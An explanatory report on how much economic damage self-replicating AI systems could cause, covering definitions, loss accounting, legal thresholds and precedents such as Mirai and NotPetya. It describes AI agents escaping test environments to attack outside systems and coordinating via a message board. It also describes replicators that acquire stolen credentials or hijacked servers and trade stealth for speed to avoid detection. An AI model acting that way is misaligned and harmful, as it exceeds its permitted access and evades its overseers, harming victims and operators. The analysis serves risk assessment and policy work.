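# How much economic damage uncontrolled AI replicators could cause

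## What uncontrolled AI replicators are and what counts as damage

An uncontrolled AI replicator is an AI system that can obtain computing power and money, use them to run working copies of itself, and repeat the process with nobody in charge. Researchers have tested models for the underlying abilities since 2023, because a system that spreads over other people's computers would be hard to find and switch off. How much economic damage such systems would cause is a separate question, and estimates vary widely. Some people expect a nuisance like the one criminals already cause with hijacked computers. Others think the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and losses in models of severe cyberattacks run into the trillions.

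Much of that gap comes from disagreement about facts, such as how fast the copies would multiply and how much each could steal. But some of it arises because people count different things. A damage estimate can include stolen money, lost sales and the wages of the engineers who clean up afterwards, and adding these together makes little sense without knowing who lost what.

### Replicators, worms and botnets

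The idea has a fairly definite origin. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, described a cluster of abilities that they named "autonomous replication and adaptation". They worked at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that then went by the name ARC Evals. A system has the cluster to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

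- make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights (the file of numbers that training produces) and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and try a different one.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer off the list, since someone could steal or leak a model's weights without any effort by the model. This is the right choice for estimating damage because victims lose the same amount whether the first copy escaped on its own or was stolen or leaked.

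They also argued that replication makes harm hard to bound, because an assessor has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years. At that scale, even crude crimes such as blackmail and ransomware (locking up a victim's data and demanding payment) could do significant harm. This is a reason to be unsure about the maximum harm, but it doesn't provide an estimate of it.

The AI agents of 2023 were nowhere near the threshold for replication. Kinniment and colleagues tested four of them, running on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks that they considered easier than real replication, and the agents finished only the easiest. One agent, told to steal a particular Harvard student's password with a fake email, researched a different person with the same name and tailored the email to that person. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication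 with no human intervention* (2025) reports that later systems did replicate themselves. It also describes Anthropic's variant of the test, which put more weight on hacking and deceiving people.

A copy is one active AI system that can help set up further copies, and the size of a replicator population is the number of copies. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical model of how such populations grow or shrink, also counts active systems rather than machines, processes or calls to an AI service. A controlling program with a dozen subagents is one copy if the whole thing acts as one system. Moving weights to a new server adds nothing to the population until a system is running there that can help add others. If a replicator has put its weights on 500 hacked servers but has working agents on only 40 of them, the population is 40, and counting servers would overstate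 it more than tenfold.

The word "copy" is a little misleading, because the new system need not be identical to the old one. Crawley and Tanaka list several ways in which a population can gain a member, and the route matters for damage because it settles who pays:

- Stolen access keys, the credentials with which a customer's software calls an AI company's models. The new copy runs on the company's hardware and the bill goes to the owner of the key.
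- Stolen computing power. The replicator breaks into servers and runs a model there, and their owner pays in electricity and lost capacity. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, this needs nothing else. With a closed model the replicator must first smuggle out the weights.
- Rented computing power. A replicator with money can be a cloud company's customer like any other, and the only victims are the people the money came from, if it was stolen.
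- Recruitment of AI systems that are already running. The operator of those systems loses the work they were supposed to be doing.

Crawley and Tanaka cite the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a real case of recruitment. Agents inside OpenAI's infrastructure set up a message board, shared the security holes they had found, and coordinated attacks on outside systems. The nearest precedent for stolen computing power is cryptojacking, in which hackers mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

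Computer worms and botnets already resemble AI replicators. A worm is a fixed program that copies itself from machine to machine, typically through one or a few security holes that its author picked in advance. Once the owners of vulnerable machines have patched those holes, the worm can no longer spread. A botnet is a network of compromised devices that act together, normally under the direction of the criminals who built or rent it. Botnets do change tactics, but only because people run them, and the police can arrest those people.

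A replicator would combine a worm's self-copying with the adaptability that a botnet gets from its operators. But while a worm can run on almost any computer, each copy of a replicator needs hardware that can run a capable model, or someone's credentials for such hardware. Most of the devices in a typical botnet (home routers, cameras, cheap PCs) could not run it.

Compromised devices might be useful to replicators in other ways. Crawley and Tanaka cite a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of agents could take over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets. A few hundred copies might then direct millions of compromised devices, and the harm per copy would be enormous. This is another reason to count copies and compromised devices separately.

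### The parts of the loss

The total loss from a population of copies splits up as follows:

total loss = (copies × time active × direct loss per copy per unit of time) + knock-on losses + response costs

Direct loss is what the copies take from their victims: money, data, computing power or working time. In an invented example, 10,000 copies that each run for 100 days and take $100 a day would run for a million copy-days in total and cause $100 million in direct loss. Real copies would differ from one another and come and go, so these figures should be read as averages.

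Knock-on losses are those that others suffer when a victim or a shared service stops working. They don't necessarily grow with the number of copies. A single copy that disables a payroll company could leave thousands of employers unable to pay their staff, while a million copies mining cryptocurrency in the background might cause almost no knock-on losses.

Response costs are what people spend or forgo to clean up, defend themselves and switch things off. In 2026, OpenAI incurred response costs, none of which went to a thief, after the Hugging Face breach and a finding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training work and made a new monitoring system, which requires roughly 20% more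 computing, compulsory for training its most capable models.

The formula is true by definition and gives no prediction until someone supplies the numbers, but it shows where two estimates differ. Two analysts might agree about everything inside the bracket and still differ a thousandfold because only one of them thinks a major shared service would go down. The formula also helps avoid counting an item twice. For example, overtime for a hospital's own technicians is both lost working time and a cleanup cost, so it should be counted under only one of those headings.

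Theft is partly a transfer, so victims can lose more than society as a whole does. Suppose a copy steals $1,000 from a bank account and spends it on rented servers. The account holder loses $1,000, but the cloud company receives $1,000 in revenue. If running the servers uses up $400 worth of electricity and equipment, society loses $400 and the other $600 only changes hands. (If the cloud company had to turn away a paying customer, society also loses the value of that customer's work.) Direct loss as defined above is the full $1,000, because it measures what victims lose. A total of direct losses therefore measures how badly victims were hurt, but overstates how much poorer the world is. The locks and guards that people buy because of theft do use up real labour and materials, and are counted under response costs.

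Gross losses can also be much larger than net losses. An online shop that is down for a day might miss $100,000 of sales. If customers come back the next day and place $70,000 of those orders, the shop's net loss of sales is $30,000. If they spend $20,000 of the remainder at a rival, the economy as a whole has lost only $10,000 of sales, and the shop still has the unsold goods. Someone who multiplies hours of downtime by average hourly revenue gets $100,000 and may well report it as the cost of the event.

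What an event would cost if it happened is also different from its expected cost, which takes into account how likely it is. An outbreak that would cost $50 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year has an expected loss of $500 million a year. A government planning its response needs the $50 billion figure, while an insurer setting a premium starts from the $500 million. Both figures are valid, but a debate won't make progress if each side uses a different one.

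### The dollar thresholds

Several institutions have set thresholds above which they treat a loss as a national emergency or a catastrophe. The oldest is in the US Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), a survey of the events most likely to test the country's preparedness. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, borrowed a threshold from it for their Loss of Control Playbook, a guide for policymakers. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most advanced AI models enacted in September 2025, sets another; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The highest threshold is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

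| Source | What the line marks | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | National-level event: cyberattack on physical infrastructure | $100 million or more | One death or more |
| Department of Homeland Security | National-level event: cyberattack on data | $1 billion or more | No line |
| Stix and colleagues | Boundary between "Deviation" and "Bounded" loss of control | About $1.4 billion | No line |
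| AGORA (SB 53) | "Catastrophic risk" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| OpenAI | "Severe harm" | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Thousands dead or gravely injured |

The department treated monetary losses and deaths as separate tests and put no dollar value on a life. It also estimated how often each event would happen separately from how bad it would be, which distinguishes expected losses from losses if the event occurs. It considered only events with a distinct beginning and end, and left out chronic problems such as intellectual property violations. That rule fits replicators badly, because a population of copies that steals steadily for years might look more like a chronic problem than a hurricane.

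Stix and colleagues reached the $1.4 billion threshold by taking the $1 billion threshold for attacks on data and adjusting it for inflation. They could have used the $100 million threshold instead, which the department itself would have chosen for a replicator that damaged physical infrastructure. They call harm below their threshold Deviation, meaning that it is limited and easy to contain. Bounded Loss of Control is harm above the threshold that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict Loss of Control is maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

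Stix and colleagues arrived at these degrees by reading 130 works on advanced AI. Forty scenarios in them involved a loss of control, and 12 of those were concrete enough to estimate the losses. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, with eight scenarios in the Bounded class and four ending in extinction. Each estimate assumes that the scenario happens, since the researchers assigned no probabilities. We also can't infer that real incidents would cause at least $30 billion in damage, because people who write scenarios about losing control of AI tend to write about disasters and are unlikely to devote a paper to an outbreak costing $200 million.

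The Playbook's measure of persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm, may not suit replicators. Stix and colleagues wanted to plot persistence against severity, but the scenarios contained little information about persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both. They acknowledge that the two can differ, and they may differ for replicators. A population that steals a few million dollars a year but that nobody can fully eradicate would be low in severity and high in persistence, and a graph with the same number on both axes cannot show that combination.

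SB 53 defines damage more narrowly than the others. The loss must come from a "single incident", a term the act doesn't define. If 10,000 copies steal $150,000 each, the total is $1.5 billion, but a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or 10,000. The act covers models that evade the control of their developer or user, and models that carry out cyberattacks or theft without meaningful human oversight. But it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a replicator running on a smaller open-weight model would fall outside it. It also refers to damage to tangible or intangible property, so on a plain reading much of the lost business and the cost of cleaning up might not count. It expressly excludes falls in the value of shares, which makes economic sense because share prices drop in anticipation of losses that an estimate will usually have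 counted already.

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is at least two hundred times California's. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, already set the threshold for catastrophic risk at hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI now also uses California's test of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. That test appears in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to show how the company complies with the new laws. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the definition of severe harm may change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, still applied the framework to a new model.

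OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also defines autonomous replication and adaptation, but differently from METR. Its definition includes surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources, and committing crimes that together amount to severe harm. A population of copies that spread around the world and caused $5 billion in damage would not meet that definition. OpenAI lists the ability under "Research Categories", which covers dangers it is still studying, because it considers the threat model not yet mature.

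Under the formula, at the invented rate of $100 per copy per day, direct losses of $1 billion would require 10 million copy-days, or about 27,000 copies running for a year. Direct losses of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, would require about 5.5 million copies running for a year. Severe harm in OpenAI's sense would therefore require about that many copies, copies that each take far more than $100 a day, or knock-on losses and response costs much larger than the amount the copies take.

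## The case that losses would stay small

People who expect little damage mostly argue that replicators couldn't spread far, and they seldom discuss money. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small AI models might be months away from copying themselves between cheap internet-connected devices. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the company's post an interesting technical paper but detected "vendor exaggeration" in it, according to Geo News (2026). He said that running a small model on cheap TVs did not make a security crisis. This suspicion is an old one in computer security, where the companies that warn of a threat often sell the protection against it. But a company with a motive to exaggerate can still be right, so the sceptical case has to rest on technical obstacles.

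Others object to how people describe the incidents of summer 2026, such as the breach of Hugging Face. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, argues that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that their test environments had extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the Hugging Face hack an example of negligence. A similar case at Anthropic fits this reading. Its models got into outside systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

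If Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right, developers could prevent many outbreaks with ordinary precautions. That would lower the expected loss, but not the loss from an outbreak that does happen. Better test environments also would not stop a criminal from setting an open-weight model loose. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, considers criminals the more realistic near-term worry. He means attackers who use AI to speed up familiar crimes, and they would normally control it. But a criminal who released such a system and then lost control of it would have created a replicator.

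### The obstacles to a large population

The technical objections build on one another. Capable models need scarce hardware, and people notice when someone takes a lot of it. The cheap devices that nobody watches can run only weak, slow models. Copies last longer if they avoid attention, which limits how much they can take. Defenders also have AI to use against them.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, argues in the Gulf News article that the smartest current models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. This describes an AI company's needs better than a replicator's, because a company needs data centres to serve millions of customers at once, while one copy needs only enough chips to hold one model.

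In a May 2026 experiment by Palisade Research, reported by Live Science, AI agents broke into deliberately vulnerable computers and set up working models there. The weight file was about 119 gigabytes, far more than a home PC can hold in memory, but it would fit in the memory of a server with two high-end AI chips, which many companies and universities own. Within a year, the success rate for the whole sequence rose from 6% to 81% with Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% with OpenAI's. Thickstun said that fears of an AI takeover of the internet would feel more realistic given evidence that a model could replicate on other systems. Palisade's result is partial evidence of this, because the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them easy targets.

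Some agents avoid the size problem. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and a free software framework and rely on an outside language model. Such an agent can replicate by copying the text files, but it depends on the company that runs the model, which can cancel the account. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic also warned of replicators that steal people's credentials for commercial AI services. Sceptics could fairly reply that this brings back the central off switch. A customer whose monthly bill jumps from $500 to $5,000 will probably complain, and the company can then block the stolen key, so the replicator's survival depends on how fast it finds new ones.

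Detection is harder to judge. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would generate large amounts of suspicious traffic. A 119-gigabyte file takes about 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection, and about 13 hours at 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home connection. The operators of a well-run network have a good chance of noticing such a transfer, but many networks aren't well run. In the Gulf News article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, says a replicator could rent its computing power or run on the account of someone who doesn't check. In either case, there may be nothing suspicious to see.

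The incidents at Anthropic give some reason to doubt that victims would notice intrusions quickly. Axios reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed its own breach, and Anthropic apparently learned of the intrusions through that review. Anthropic had the logs and employs people to study this danger. A hacked business without those resources, such as a dental practice, could take much longer to notice.

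Hardly anyone monitors a TV box or a security camera, so a replicator could hide there, but it would have very little computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the one open-weight model that completed Anthropic's simplified replication test unaided takes up more than a terabyte, while fifteen TV boxes working together ran a far smaller model at 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. Models small enough for cheap devices could not reliably complete the test. Parts of the replication process could take days on such hardware, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

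This is the best-supported step in the argument, since the evidence comes from the company that issued the warning, but it may not hold for long. Anthropic projected that small models would reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Geo News that the likelihood of AI models spreading on their own is unknown, but neither zero nor guaranteed. Better small models would still run slowly on cheap devices, which gives defenders time. However, Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, points out in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) that there may be no single place to shut such a system down.

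According to TechRadar, Anthropic says that an AI worm must trade stealth against speed, and that this favours defenders. Spreading quickly produces unusual traffic and emptying bank accounts produces complaints, so after a few months of clean-up the surviving copies would mostly be those that had attracted little attention, perhaps using some spare computing power and stealing small sums. But if caution makes the copies' attempts to spread succeed too rarely, the population falls below the growth threshold in Crawley and Tanaka's model and shrinks.

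The argument's weakness is its assumption that people can trace harm to the copy that caused it. Someone who loses money to an online scam does not know which server the scam ran on. The server's owner may have lost only some electricity, and so has little reason to investigate. A copy can therefore do a lot of harm to strangers without its host noticing much. The argument also applies only to populations that last, because copies that do all their damage in one weekend gain little from being hard to find the following month.

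Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, predicts an internet full of attacking and defending agents, and suggests that people may need to release their own agents to act like white blood cells. Large technology companies can probably keep up with attackers, but Gulf News notes that smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water treatment plants can take years to patch their software and build defences.

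Owners can't patch some devices at all. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. The same article mentions Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 2 million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Defensive AI would therefore protect the best-run organisations first and leave a large pool of weak targets. A sceptic can answer that these devices make poor hosts for AI and that their owners have little worth stealing, which is a fair answer for a TV box but a much weaker one for a hospital.

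### What Mirai did and what it cost

Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, is the most useful precedent for the view that losses would be small. It spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of household devices, and one of its attacks disrupted some of the world's best-known websites, yet documented losses come to only a few million dollars.

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai's growth by recording the probes that infected devices sent to a block of 4.7 million internet addresses. Mirai spread by a crude method. It scanned the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers, then tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, mostly factory defaults. When a login worked, the infected device reported the new device to a server, a second program installed Mirai on that device, and it began scanning too.

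Mirai started spreading on 1 August 2016 and infected 64,500 devices within 20 hours, at first doubling about every 75 minutes. That September, 200,000 to 300,000 devices were infected. The number briefly reached 600,000 in late November, after variants began to exploit a flaw in home routers, but fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the number of infected devices held steady for weeks, presumably because restarted devices still had their old passwords and other infected devices soon reinfected them. Network operators probably contributed more than restarts to the later decline. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network, the worst affected, fell by 98.5% between September and February, and Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the November attack. Ten networks held 44% of the infections, so a handful of companies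 could remove a large share of them once they decided to act, which supports the sceptics' case.

Mirai's most famous attack, on 21 October 2016, targeted Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. About 107,000 internet addresses sent junk traffic to Dyn's servers. Antonakakis and colleagues matched 71% of them to devices running Mirai's scans, so machines not infected with Mirai may also have taken part.

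They think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming companies, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* confirms that the aim was to take Sony's PlayStation Network offline. Twitter, Amazon, PayPal and Netflix also depended on Dyn, and their sites became unreachable or unreliable for several hours. Many of the losses were therefore unintended knock-on effects.

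Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue. That works out at roughly $25 for each address in the attack.

SC Media's *Court orders Mirai developer to shell out $8.6 million in damages* reports the restitution that a court imposed on Paras Jha, one of Mirai's developers, for attacks on Rutgers University, where he was a student. This larger figure is less relevant than it looks, because most of the attacks must have used something other than Mirai. The U.S. Department of Justice dates them from November 2014 to September 2016, and Mirai began to spread only in August 2016. The Open University puts Rutgers's resulting spending on better security at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The two figures needn't conflict, because restitution can cover other losses, but the gap between them shows how much an estimate depends on which losses it includes.

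Sony's $2.7 million is one company's lost revenue from one attack. Dyn, Southern New Hampshire University and others also lost advertising revenue or paid for repairs, but the Justice Department's announcement gives no total. Customers left Dyn afterwards, according to Corero, which sells protection against such attacks. Dyn's loss was partly a transfer to its competitors. Corero says one can only speculate about the revenue lost worldwide. Sony's figure excludes the outage at Deutsche Telekom in November and whatever other companies spent on protection in response to the attack on Dyn.

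Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 Mirai attacks on 5,046 targets over five months. Total losses would have reached $100 million if the average target had lost about $20,000. Many of the targets were game servers and obscure websites whose owners probably lost much less, while Dyn and some others surely lost more. A true total in the tens of millions seems plausible, though these records don't rule out a higher one. Sony's $2.7 million is only a lower bound on the total cost of Mirai.

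A replicator might pick more lucrative targets than Mirai's operators, who were mostly interested in games. The police caught some of those operators, but a replicator would have none to catch.

### What would keep losses below $100 million

This figure is the Department of Homeland Security's threshold for attacks on physical infrastructure, not one the sceptics chose. It is a convenient upper limit for what counts as "small".

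Losses would stay below about $100 million a year only if there were few copies or each copy took very little. At the invented rate of $100 per copy per day, the population could average no more than about 2,700 copies over a year. At $10 a day, it could average 27,000. The arguments about hardware and detection make limits like these believable as long as capable models need expensive servers.

Losses would stay small only if no service that many others depend on failed for long. Outages would have to last hours, as Dyn's did, and mostly hit businesses whose customers could come back the next day. Scarce hardware would do little to prevent a longer failure, because a few copies on good servers could direct a botnet of cheap devices like the ones that attacked Dyn.

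The response would also have to be cheap. If 10,000 organisations each spent $10,000 checking their systems after an outbreak, that would cost $100 million even if the copies had stolen nothing. Defensive AI might make each check cheaper, but it might also lead organisations to check more often. For the total to stay below $100 million, most organisations would have to decide, correctly, that the outbreak didn't require them to do anything expensive.

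## The case that losses would match the worst computer worms

Mirai did relatively little economic damage for a computer worm because its operators left the devices they hijacked running. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in June 2017, made the computers it reached unusable, and eight large companies reported combined costs of about $1.8 billion. Some researchers expect AI replicators to resemble this kind of malware and to get in through the same unpatched software and reused passwords. If they are right, the worst worms are a reasonable guide to the cost of a bad outbreak, which would be billions of dollars, or perhaps tens of billions.

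In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) quotes Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech computer scientist who co-authored the main study of Mirai, as saying that AI will "change the economics between attackers and defenders". Bonifacic, however, presents the threat as less novel than it seems.

For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a prototype AI worm and tested it on an isolated network. Human attackers tend to pick valuable targets because each attack takes time and computing power. The prototype ran its language model on machines it had already taken over, so each further infection cost the attacker nothing. Guan and colleagues conclude that every machine on the internet becomes a potential target, since even one with no data worth stealing can serve as a base for the next attack.

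Neither Bailey nor Guan and colleagues estimate the damage in dollars. The range of billions to tens of billions is an inference from the cost of past worms.

### What cheaper attacks would change

An attack is profitable when the chance of success multiplied by the expected takings is greater than the cost of trying. Suppose each break-in takes a skilled criminal $5,000 of time and one in five succeeds. Only targets that would yield more than $25,000 are worth attacking, so the criminal would ignore a village garage with $2,000 to steal. If an attempt cost $50 at the same success rate, any target that would yield more than $250 would be worth attacking, including the garage.

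Cheaper attacks would therefore add victims, but mostly ones with little to lose. If a million businesses that attackers used to ignore each lost $1,000, the total would be $1 billion, which is serious but less than the phrase "every machine on the internet" might suggest.

Further infections also take computing time, even if they cost an attacker no money. The prototype made hundreds of calls to its language model for each target, and a stolen chip that is working on the garage can't work on a bank at the same time. As long as suitable chips are scarce, a copy that seeks money has the same reason as a human criminal to try the bank first. Every attempt also risks discovery. A replicator that nobody controls has no attacker whose money it could save, so the relevant measure is the number of successful break-ins per hour of stolen computing.

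### Six worms and their price tags

The table shows six of the best-known outbreaks. The counts of infected machines for Code Red and Slammer are the most reliable, because researchers at CAIDA, a San Diego group that measures internet traffic, and their collaborators counted the addresses from which each worm was scanning for new machines to infect. The count for the Morris worm began as a guess that it had reached a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers then online.

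The loss estimates come from different kinds of sources. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, gave the range for Morris. Computer Economics, an American research firm, estimated the losses from ILOVEYOU and Code Red. The figure for Slammer is from mi2g, a London security consultancy, and the one for WannaCry is from Cyence, a company that models cyber risk for insurers. Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, confirmed the NotPetya figure to the magazine Wired.

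| Worm | Machines affected | Speed of spread | Loss estimate | Who made it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | About 6,000 | About a day | $100,000 to $10 million | General Accounting Office; a rough range |
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | Tens of millions | Worldwide within a day | About $8.75 billion | Computer Economics; clean-up labour plus lost working time |
| Code Red (2001) | About 359,000 | Under 14 hours | About $2.6 billion | Computer Economics; clean-up labour plus lost working time |
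| Slammer (2003) | About 75,000 | Most within 10 minutes | $950 million to $1.2 billion in five days | mi2g; lost productivity, by its own formula |
| WannaCry (2017) | More than 200,000 | A few days, mostly the first | Up to $4 billion | Cyence; a model built for insurers |
| NotPetya (2017) | Unknown; about 49,000 at the shipping company Maersk alone | Hours | More than $10 billion | White House assessment; method unpublished |

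ILOVEYOU arrived as an email attachment and needed somebody to open it. The others in the group spread without such help, at least once they were inside a network.

A worm's speed is a poor guide to the losses it causes. Slammer was by far the fastest, but its estimated loss is the lowest of the five from this century. The number of machines infected doesn't predict losses well either. Dividing each estimated loss by that number gives at most a few hundred dollars per machine for ILOVEYOU, about $7,000 for Code Red and up to $20,000 for WannaCry. A damage estimate for an AI replicator could therefore be wrong by a factor of fifty even if the number of computers it would reach were known exactly.

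The list is also skewed toward disasters. Most worms did so little damage that nobody estimated the losses, and Mirai is probably closer to the typical case. The six cases give some idea of what a bad outbreak would cost, but not of how likely one is.

### What NotPetya cost, company by company

NotPetya has the largest estimate in the table. It is also the best documented, because its victims included listed companies that had to tell their shareholders what had happened. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traced how NotPetya spread and how it affected the victims' customers.

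The attackers planted a backdoor in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine widely used for their taxes, so NotPetya reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. It then used EternalBlue, a tool that hackers had leaked from the US National Security Agency, to enter Windows computers that lacked a recent patch. On those computers, it used another hacking tool, Mimikatz, to collect network administrators' passwords from memory. With the passwords it could enter patched machines too, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole company.

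NotPetya was disguised as ransomware, but its makers hadn't designed it to keep track of the decryption codes, so paying was pointless. The attackers had collected only about $10,000 by 4 July, according to Minárik in *NotPetya (2017)*. Businesses had to replace damaged hard drives one by one, so factories and other critical systems took weeks to come back (Fortune, 2017).

The fullest account by a victim is in Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*, the American drug company's annual filing to the securities regulator. It lists these effects:

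- about $260 million of lost sales in 2017, because Merck could not fill some orders;
- $285 million of extra manufacturing and clean-up costs, after insurers had paid about $45 million;
- $125 million less in sales of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the human papillomavirus, because Merck ran short and borrowed doses from a US government stockpile;
- an expected $200 million of lost sales in 2018, from the backlog of orders.

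Merck's 2017 items come to $670 million, the figure Crosignani and colleagues use. Adding the 2018 item brings the total to $870 million, which other accounts often quote instead. Merck later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers for the same attack.

None of these totals is an exact measure of economic damage. Adding lost sales to extra costs overstates the damage, because a lost sale costs a company only the profit on that sale, and an idle factory uses fewer ingredients. Merck blamed the vaccine shortage partly on unexpectedly high demand, and it planned to return the remaining doses in 2018, so part of the $125 million was probably only delayed. But an estimate for society as a whole should include the insurers' $45 million, because the insurers bore that cost. Merck had sales of $40 billion that year and told its shareholders that cyberattacks had not had a material effect on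 its finances.

Maersk's *Annual Report 2017* (2018) puts the effect of NotPetya on profitability at $250 million to $300 million, nearly all of it at the company's container line in the third quarter. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, according to Crosignani and colleagues, so it lost about $5,000 to $6,000 per machine. Sony lost about $25 per address in the Mirai attack on Dyn. The loss per infected machine therefore varies widely between, for example, a home camera that sends junk traffic and a shipping company's erased server.

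FedEx's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) estimates a loss of $400 million, mostly in revenue, because its subsidiary TNT Express carried fewer shipments. Merck, FedEx and Maersk together account for three quarters of the $1.8 billion. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million because its systems were not fully integrated. Beiersdorf, which makes skin cream, had about 35 million euros of sales delayed from one quarter to the next, and counting these as lost would overstate the damage.

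The documented total grew as the accounts came in. At the end of 2017, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* cited a count of $1.2 billion from the security company Cybereason and suggested that the real costs were much higher.

Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the eight companies' customers, who had lost a supplier for days or weeks, lost $7.3 billion in profits, which is four times what the companies themselves reported losing. They consider this estimate conservative. The customers got through the disruption by spending cash reserves and borrowing from banks, and they kept up investment and employment. Those with few alternative suppliers suffered most. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant losses among the customers' own customers or the eight companies' suppliers.

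This is probably the most useful result in the record for estimating the damage replicators could cause. It suggests that when malware disables large suppliers, the knock-on losses can be several times the direct losses, so an estimate that counts only direct losses would miss most of the damage. It also suggests that the damage fades quickly along the supply chain, at least when the interruption lasts weeks and banks are still lending.

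The two parts add up to $9.1 billion, close to the famous $10 billion. The match is partly luck. The eight companies do not include any victims in Ukraine, which NotPetya hit hardest, or any hospitals, government agencies or private firms. Including them would raise the total. But some customers switched to rival suppliers, and subtracting the rivals' gains would lower it.

### Why the totals are weak

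Large totals for worms usually come from multiplication. The estimator takes the number of infected machines, assumes how many hours each took to repair and how many hours its user sat idle, and multiplies by wages:

loss = machines × (repair hours × technician's wage + idle hours × user's wage × share of work lost)

If a hypothetical worm infected a million office PCs and each needed two hours of repair at $50 an hour, the repairs would cost $100 million. If each user earned $40 an hour and got nothing done during eight hours without a computer, the lost work would add $320 million, for a total of $420 million.

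But people can still do some work without computers. After NotPetya, Maersk handled about 80% of its normal volume by working manually. If the users of the million PCs also lost only a fifth of their work, the second item would fall to $64 million and the total to $164 million. The share of work lost is the hardest quantity in the formula to observe, and setting it at 100% is the easiest way to get a large total. The method can also underestimate losses, because it omits spoiled goods, missed sales and harm to the victims' customers.

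The estimate for Code Red is odd. At $50 an hour, $7,000 per infected machine would pay for 140 hours of labour, but restarting a server was enough to remove the original worm. Either most of the money went on something else, such as checking healthy servers, or the assumed hours were far too high.

Surveys of victims are the main alternative, but they can be worse. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research, explains why in its study of the surveys behind most estimates of what cybercrime costs. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $50 to the average loss per person. When the average is multiplied by 200 million adults, that one unverified answer adds $10 billion to the estimated national loss.

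Real surveys come close to this. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission excluded the answers of two of its about 5,000 respondents. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated national loss, roughly tripling it.

The cause is a heavy tail, in which a few victims suffer most of the loss. Florêncio and Herley use a standard formula for such distributions, known as Pareto distributions. The share W of the total that falls on the top fraction P of people is

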